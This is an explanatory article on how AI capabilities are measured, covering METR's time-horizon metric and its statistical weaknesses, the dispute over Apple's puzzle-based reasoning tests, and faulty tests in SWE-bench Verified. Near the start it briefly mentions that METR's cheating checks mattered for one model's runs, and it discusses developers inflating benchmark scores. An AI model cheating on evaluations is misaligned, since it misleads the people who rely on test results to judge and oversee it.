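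The model then attempts the tasks in a harness that METR has adjusted on a separate, smaller set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, down from about eight in the original study. Software and then people check the runs for cheating and whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The cheating check later mattered a great deal for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run ends as a pass or a fail.

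The last step is to fit a curve to these results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

This is the formula from item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The slope *β* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

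Suppose a model passes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The formula can be rearranged so that the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. The odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones:

(*h*/15)^*β* = 4 and (*h*/240)^*β* = 1/4

Multiplying the two equations gives *h*² = 15 × 240, so *h* is 60 minutes, and putting that back into either equation gives *β* = 1. These values nearly match the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. On this curve, the model would pass 11% of eight-hour tasks.

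A 60-minute horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. People often take it to mean that the model can work alone for an hour, which would be a false positive or a false negative depending on the job. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The success rate is also an average, and a model's chance of passing can vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

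### A task set outgrown in a year

By the end of 2025 the best models were passing most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, had faulty graders or allowed cheating. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more of human work rose from 14 to 31.

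METR then measured 14 of its 33 models again. The table gives some of the results in minutes.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

None of these models had changed, and most of the new estimates were within the old error margins. But the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. In the two years or so between the later GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.1 times by the old estimates and 6.5 times by the new ones. Across all models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and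 considers the larger task set an improvement.

The extra tasks narrowed the error margins. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The margins widened again about a month later, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for that model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She wrote that she didn't take the 12 hours literally, but that the result made her forecast look much too cautious. The set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

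In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The intervals for the two models overlap almost completely, so these readings alone could not establish whether the newer model was better, or by how much.

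### A few long tasks decide the reading

A time horizon has no upper limit, so saturation appears as a wide margin of error. METR calculates the margin by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its results, with repeats, and fitting the curve again each time. Some draws leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed, so the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the set. This is how the upper end of the margin for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, although no task was longer than about 30 hours.

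At this end of the range, the slope affects the estimated time horizon as much as the results do. Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks and there is little evidence about longer ones. The curve then crosses 50% at 16 hours if *β* = 1, at 22.6 hours if *β* = 0.8, and at 10 hours if *β* = 1.5.

METR found that its fitted curves were too shallow because the fitting program mistakenly included a regularization term, a penalty on steep slopes. Such penalties normally stop a fit from following noise, but this one made strong models' horizons too long, because a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing it in March 2026 cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

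The mistake led Alexander Barry to test other choices in the analysis for METR (2026). In one experiment, he changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which can raise the 50% horizon.

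Barry also tried giving all models the same slope. This version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did, and it gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of the tasks are public, including five machine learning research tasks from a set called RE-Bench. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from four RE-Bench tasks on which it passed at least 86% of its runs, compared with between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5.

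Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, which makes contamination a less likely explanation for the jump. Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks where the goal is to write the fastest or most accurate program possible. Barry concluded that the jump was probably real and that it showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

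*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, raised the same concern about the original set. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks were in that range. METR had published the topics of those tasks, so a developer could raise its models' measured horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the exponential trend rests on six years of results and on other datasets. That is good support for the trend, but it doesn't help someone compare two models released in the same month.

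Running each task more often would not help much either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the runs were independent, METR's curves would predict about 60%. Another run of the same task therefore usually adds little information, and a more precise estimate needs new long tasks.

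### How long a task really takes

All these calculations treat the human times as exact. Barry compared repeated attempts at the same task and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, so most of the tasks that determine the newest readings have only estimated times.

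Random errors in the task ratings probably make the longest ratings too high, so a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. A task rated at 20 hours is more likely to be a 10-hour task that somebody overestimated than a 40-hour task that somebody underestimated, because very long tasks are rare in the set. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the ratings, measuring how far the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6. He treats this figure as rough because adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

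| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As METR published them | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Every figure in the table lies inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one only just does.

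They are all lower than the published reading, but a different correction raises it. METR uses only successful human attempts, and in the original study 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took the failures into account and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main designers, had already explained the choice in a list of its limitations for METR (2026). He wrote that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length, and that including the failures would make the tasks look longer. The two corrections are similar in size and push in opposite directions, so it would be a mistake to apply only one and call the result the true horizon.

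ErnestScribbler also considered an error that affects every task in the same direction. If METR's contractors were consistently slow or fast by as much as individuals typically differ in speed, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, mainly because the maintainers already knew it. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. An experienced employee might need only ten or twenty minutes, so an employer who reads the horizon as hours of experienced staff time will greatly overestimate what the model can do.

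### Longer tasks, and what they cost

After the May notice, METR needed tasks long enough for the best models to fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design. As models improve, each new set costs more than the last and probably stays useful for less time.

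Developers can also train their models on the same kinds of automatically graded task that METR uses. Kwa points out that, to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones developers train on. Most projects that take a person months involve colleagues, managers and changes of plan. METR's tasks had none of these, so it isn't clear what a three-year time horizon would mean. It might mean doing a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no help at all.

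METR released new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks with checkable answers. They found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

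The new doubling time is half the original seven months, but most of that change had appeared in earlier estimates. For models released since 2024, the first task set gave 109 days, which is also 3.6 months, and version 1.1 gave 89 days. So the November figure supports the view that progress sped up around 2024, but it is not evidence of another acceleration in 2026.

### Why the trend is more certain than the hours

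If METR rated every task at twice its true length, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two models' horizons and the time horizons take to double would stay the same. The trend can therefore be accurate even when errors make a single reading nearly useless. Errors from the choice of tasks also tend to raise or lower all models' horizons together, which is why Kwa and colleagues were from the start more confident in the slope than in individual horizons.

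ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human working times widened the intervals around individual models' time horizons by 14%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is vulnerable to errors that grow with the length of the task. If METR found stronger engineers for its hardest tasks, they would finish sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have, and the hard tasks would look too short. If an eightfold increase in true length then appeared as a fourfold increase, METR would record two doublings instead of three, and progress would look a third slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and asked METR for more. Estimated times could cause an error in either direction. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has pointed out that consistently wrong estimates for the long tasks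 could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a spline, a curve whose slope can vary, to data from 228 tasks and 26 models. They also let each task be easier or harder for AI than its human time suggests.

In one analysis that fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line, difficulty for AI rose steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A 20-minute task is not much harder for a model than a three-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, mostly because it was more accurate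 for models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models the two curves nearly coincide, so this criticism doesn't explain away the recent long horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that makes no reference to hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at its tasks than of the hours on its axis. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

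It is unclear whether the trend will continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the data. All four fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about September 2027. That calculation assumes that difficulty keeps rising with human time beyond 30 hours as it did for shorter tasks, and nobody has the data to check this. If difficulty levels off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could shoot up with little improvement in the models, and if it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while the models continue to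 improve.

### Clean tasks and messy work

The most common complaint about METR's tasks is that they are too clean. Each comes with clear instructions, everything needed to do it and a program that checks the result. Real work often has none of these. To measure how messy their longer tasks were, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources, unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time, and counted how many each task had. The average was 3.2 and the maximum was 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

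Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, with each extra feature of messiness lowering the success rate by about 8%. But they improved just as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in a little over two years in both the messier half and the cleaner half. This suggests that progress isn't confined to the tidiest problems, but it is weaker evidence about work like a research paper, since no task in the set was nearly as messy.

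Even in software, an automatic grader may pass work that people would not accept. METR reports that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole, as a project's maintainers would. Outside software, a METR follow-up found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa mentions an estimate of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

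METR has also told critics that horizons grew exponentially in the other fields it studied. One critic answered, in a comment at Transformer, that the benchmarks in those fields have the same faults: many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are just as unrealistic, and developers train hard for all of them. If so, the agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence for the exponential trend.

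The choice of harness has mattered less here than it did on CORE-Bench. When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Success rates differed by a statistically significant amount only for GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. All the changes in horizon were well within the published intervals, but the largest were about a third, enough to reorder models with similar horizons.

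Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with data from inside the companies. He estimated 80% horizons for recent models by extending METR's results with Epoch AI's index, and they were 33 times as long as the horizon he derived from OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks and 41 times as long as the one he derived from Google's. This is a strong warning against using the time horizon to predict how much work a company can hand over, but weaker evidence that METR measured wrongly. Naam tested an extrapolation, and if staff judge a task's length by their own pace, the 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between maintainers and contractors could account for much of the gap. Kwa had also warned that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more,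 and METR cannot measure horizons at that level. He estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks or grading. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

For the November update, METR also tried tasks that require judgment and that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit the complaint that models are much better at work a program can check.

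They do not show that models have stopped improving at the rest, and Kinniment and colleagues report progress on the hard-to-score tasks too. Being judged "useful" by METR's own specialists is also a demanding standard. If every design falls below it, counting the useful designs cannot show whether the latest ones came closer than those of earlier models.

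## Harder or only longer? The dispute over Apple's puzzle tests

METR's time horizon treats tasks as harder if they take people longer. In a study published in June 2025, researchers at Apple similarly treated larger puzzles as harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) enlarged four puzzles step by step and reported that the accuracy of every reasoning model they tested dropped to zero past some size. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied that many of the failures were false negatives, because the models had lacked room to write their answers or had been given unsolvable puzzles.

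### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Enlarging a puzzle is an easy way to make a test harder, because nobody has to write new questions and a program can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task at size *N* | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 |
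| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers along a row with one empty cell, by sliding or jumping forward | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river in a small boat | grows roughly in line with *N* |
| Blocks World | Restack *N* blocks in a given order, moving only top blocks | grows roughly in line with *N* |

In River Crossing, an actor may not be with anyone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too.

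Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the moves in each answer and marked the answer wrong if any move was illegal.

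On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds scored zero at large sizes. In Tower of Hanoi, R1 solved 18% of the puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and made its first mistake at about the fourth move.

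Two other results made the failures look like more than careless mistakes. As the puzzles grew, the models at first spent more tokens on reasoning, but near the size where they began to fail they spent fewer, even though they were far below the token limit. When the prompt included a complete method for solving Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size.

### Six pairs and a boat for three

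In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat in every puzzle with more than three pairs, but it can't get six pairs across.

To see why, suppose all six pairs start on the left bank. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first boat to bring agents to the right bank carries at most three of them, so the right bank then has at most three pairs. Somebody has to row back, and the only safe choices are to send one complete pair, which leaves at least four agents on the left, or every agent on the right, which puts all six on the left again.

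Four agents don't fit in the boat, so after one pair has rowed back, the only safe load for the next crossing is another complete pair. That restores the earlier position, with at most three pairs on the right. The group can never get the last agents across, however many trips it makes. With five pairs, sending one pair back leaves only three agents on the left, who fit in the boat, and the whole group can cross in 11 trips.

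An answer that correctly called the six-pair puzzle impossible would still have failed, which is a false reject. But these false rejects did not cause the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing at three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues print one answer in which it broke the rule with just two pairs, although the prompt included a correct solution to that puzzle as an example of the format. The revised version of their paper drops the puzzles with six or more pairs, but the collapse still occurs at the same point.

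A stronger model did far better on the solvable puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each of a range of these puzzles. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can be done in 197 crossings by repeating one pattern: two pairs cross, then one pair rows back. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes only 11 crossings but where very few sequences of moves work. So even among solvable puzzles, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

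### Room to write the answer

The other main criticism concerned Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write one move. The last column below shows how often a model would write the whole list of moves without a mistake if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
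| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

With 15 disks, the list of moves is about five times as long as the 64,000-token limit, so no model could have passed, however good its reasoning. The list is already too long at 13 disks, and the revised Apple paper stops at 12.

The token limit does not explain failures at eight or nine disks, where the list takes up less than a tenth of the available tokens. Lawsen's first draft seemed to explain them by assuming that models rewrite the whole list after every move, but readers objected that models don't do this. In the corrected comment, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that models choose to stop, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". The Decoder reports that Lawsen, who had the model Claude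 Opus write most of the comment, meant it as a joke, and that it contains many mistakes. Some of the puzzles were impossible regardless, but the argument about length deserves less trust.

Stopping early can account for only some of the failures. A model that stops early leaves a short list of correct moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 50 with eight disks and move 100 with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi, and no answer ran out of tokens. The paper concludes that the token limit was not the main obstacle.

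Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. It also reasoned less per request on the puzzles it could not solve, and the prospect of a long answer can't easily explain that, since each answer was short. But their method adds a difficulty, because the model has to work out from the position of the disks how much of the solution is complete.

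### Why a collapse can look sudden

In the table's last column, the model is equally accurate on every move, yet its success rate falls from 97% with five disks to 2% with 12. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a tiny chance of error on each move soon makes nearly every answer wrong.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that a sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching, because a model that really reasoned would get worse gradually. But they also give the formula behind the table, in which the chance of success is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. That formula produces a steep drop whatever causes the errors, so the steepness of the curve is poor evidence of how a model works.

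A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results either. A first mistake around move 50 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate a model would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. The models must have become less accurate on each move as the puzzle grew. Random sampling doesn't explain the failures, since R1 still failed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues made it pick the most likely token every time. This is the strongest part of Apple's case, though it shows a failure to carry out a long procedure more clearly than a failure to find one.

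### Steps, depth and output

Enlarging a puzzle can change three things at once: the number of steps in the solution, the depth of reasoning needed to choose each step, and the amount the model has to write. Tower of Hanoi mostly adds steps and output, because a simple rule gives the next move at any size. River Crossing with five pairs has few steps, but the solver has to think well ahead. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise lists solution length as only one of three properties that limit what such models can learn. The other two are the number of possible moves and how local their effects are.

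One way to separate these is to change one and hold the others constant. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) keeps the puzzle at ten disks and varies how many of the opening moves the model must list. The prompt gives a rule for choosing the disk: write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. Move 4 is 100 in binary, so the third disk moves. The disks also carry shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution won't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the list got longer, so more steps and more writing are enough to cause a collapse even when the puzzle stays the same size.

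Lawsen did roughly the reverse, keeping 15 disks but asking for a short program that prints the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, each using under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable percentage. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could have worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard programming exercise that they had surely seen many times.

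Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also use familiarity to explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so much better on Tower of Hanoi than on River Crossing. They suspect that the web has few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. They add, correctly, that an 11-move River Crossing puzzle has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi, but a solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi rule doesn't search. The model may have done better on Tower of Hanoi because the puzzle is familiar or because its rule is simple, and the results fit both explanations. A fair test between them would need a puzzle that is new to the model but has an equally simple rule.

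### What newer models do

On Checker Jumping, the trouble sometimes lies in copying. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, told models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh call that gave only the current position. The model had to write its move and the resulting position. With repeated answers to each step and a vote among them, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting had these success rates:

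| Checkers of each colour | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one move at a time with voting | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

The assumption that a bigger puzzle is simply harder cannot explain that row. The model repeatedly got the same few steps wrong, so voting did not help. With 13 checkers of each colour, its main mistake on the two worst steps was to write one blue checker too many in a long run of blue checkers. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, which might remove the problem without changing the puzzle, but they have not tried it. When they had the model look eight moves ahead from recent positions whenever its answers disagreed, its success rate with 17 checkers of each colour rose from zero to 80%.

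Tower of Hanoi suits the one-move method better because errors are rare at every step. Pushkin and Abbé cite an earlier project in which Meyerson and colleagues used separate calls and voting to complete a million steps without an error. A tester who saw only the single-answer results would greatly underestimate what such a system can do.

Newer models also do well on Blocks World. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) measures a puzzle's size by multiplying the height of the towers, their width and the number of goals. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans up to a size of about 40,000, then began to fail completely on many puzzles. LAMA, a conventional planning program, failed at the smallest sizes. On a disguised version that replaced the blocks with an abstract graph, Gemini 3 Pro solved some puzzles above 100,000, though its first errors came earlier.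 This makes it unlikely that the model was just remembering solutions. The models in Apple's study scored zero on puzzles with about 30 or more blocks, but the two scales are too different for an exact comparison.

These models still fail on large enough puzzles. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and report sharp drops in accuracy across them. All of these results date from April 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover the leading models of late 2026. Apple's broader suggestion of a fundamental barrier now looks less plausible, since GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 fifteen months after Apple's paper.

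### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what a person does in a particular test. Performance also depends on memory, attention and understanding the instructions. A young child may understand an idea but fail a test of it because the question is long or the answer is hard to express. Developmental psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands, and have long argued about how many of young children's failures they explain.

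Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same effect in language models by measuring each ability with a more demanding and a less demanding method. For example, asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is more demanding than checking whether it gives the correct version a higher probability than a faulty one. Models scored lower with the more demanding method on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and grammar judgments. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data, so a demanding test also exaggerates how far these models are behind others.

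This supports the critics' general point, but a model's failure is not always a fault in the test. Pushkin and Abbé note that restructuring a large program or translating a proof into formal language also means carrying out thousands of simple steps without a mistake. A model's failure to write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves is probably a false negative if the test is used to judge whether it understands the puzzle, but a correct result if the test is used to judge whether it can be left to carry out a long procedure in one go.

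### What a fair puzzle test needs

A fair test first needs proof that each puzzle has a solution. For small puzzles, a program can search every position. For larger ones, the test's makers can store a solution or prove a general rule like the one for boats. They can also include impossible puzzles, as long as they accept "no solution" as the right answer.

The model also needs enough tokens to answer. The test's makers can work out the length of the shortest answer in advance and allow plenty of extra tokens for reasoning. They can also keep the answer short at any puzzle size by asking only for the next ten moves from randomly chosen positions. The results should list early stops separately from wrong moves, because they need different explanations.

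Finally, the grader should accept every correct answer and reject the rest. In Blocks World, Apple originally asked models for the shortest solution, although the grader accepted any legal one. As Lawsen pointed out, finding the shortest can be far harder, so a model that followed the instructions took on more work than the test required. The revised prompt drops this requirement. It is also easy to miss when a grader accepts wrong answers. Utsho and colleagues' rules for Checker Jumping allow jumps only over the opposite colour, but the checking program they print also accepts jumps over the same colour. Running a grader on a few answers known to be wrong would catch this.

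A grader can accept a program instead of a list of moves by running the program and checking its output. This is fair if the test is meant to show whether the model knows a method, but a test of whether the model can carry out the method still needs the list of moves.

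## Coding tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones: SWE-bench and its successors

A program can grade a Tower of Hanoi solution by replaying its moves and checking them against the puzzle's rules. Bug fixes are harder to grade because engineers might fix the same bug in many different ways, and a grader has to accept every correct fix while rejecting those that only seem to work. The best-known coding benchmarks grade fixes using tests that programmers originally wrote to check one particular fix, and these tests reject some correct fixes and accept some wrong ones.

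### How SWE-bench marks a code change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. On GitHub, a reported problem is called an issue, and a proposed change to the code is called a pull request. Each task is built from an issue and the pull request that fixed it, which the project's maintainers merged. The model gets the code as it was before the fix, along with the text of the issue, and writes its own change, or patch.

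The grader then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the original fix, so it checks whether the patch solves the issue. The second set passes both before and after the original fix, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

Most of the problems come from the first set of tests. Their writers usually knew what the fix looked like, down to its function names, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI added that the software the tests run on was sometimes hard to set up, so tests failed no matter what the model wrote.

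In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three independently checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon reported scores on it in nearly every major model release. Epoch AI, which also runs the benchmark, judged its remaining error rate relatively low.

### An audit of the tasks that models kept failing

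By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and another team checked every fault they reported.

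They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. OpenAI called these narrow tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned, which OpenAI called wide tests. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test because it requires a function name that the issue never mentions. Pylint checks Python code, and one of its parts draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue describes how these diagrams ignore type hints, the notes in which a programmer states that, say, the variable *a* holds text. A model has to make the hints appear in the diagram. The original contributor did this with a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name in its opening lines. If a model puts the same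 logic in a function with another name, the import fails, the test file doesn't load, and the patch fails before any test checks a diagram.

The fault in sympy-18199 is a wide test. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The issue is that the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, if *a* is 17 × 17, *n* is 5 and *p* is 17, then 0 is an answer, because 17 × 17 and 0 to the fifth power both leave no remainder when divided by 17. Fixing this takes only a small change, but the original pull request also fixed two other issues and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The tests cover all of these changes, but the models were given only the issue about zero, so OpenAI's models often fixed it correctly and still failed.

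The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though people have sometimes quoted it for the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked those tasks because o3, a strong model, struggled with them, and a task that rejects right answers is much more likely to be in that group than a sound one. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of the full 500. Nobody audited the other 362 in this round. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests must be possible to pass, but they could still be too lenient, and o3 may have remembered some of the fixes.

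If no honest solution could pass the 82 flawed tasks, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the models' apparent slowdown was partly due to flaws in the test, much as wrong answer keys had limited scores on FrontierMath. The 83.6% limit is approximate because OpenAI described the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model can occasionally guess a name like `get_annotation`.

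### Models that had seen the answers

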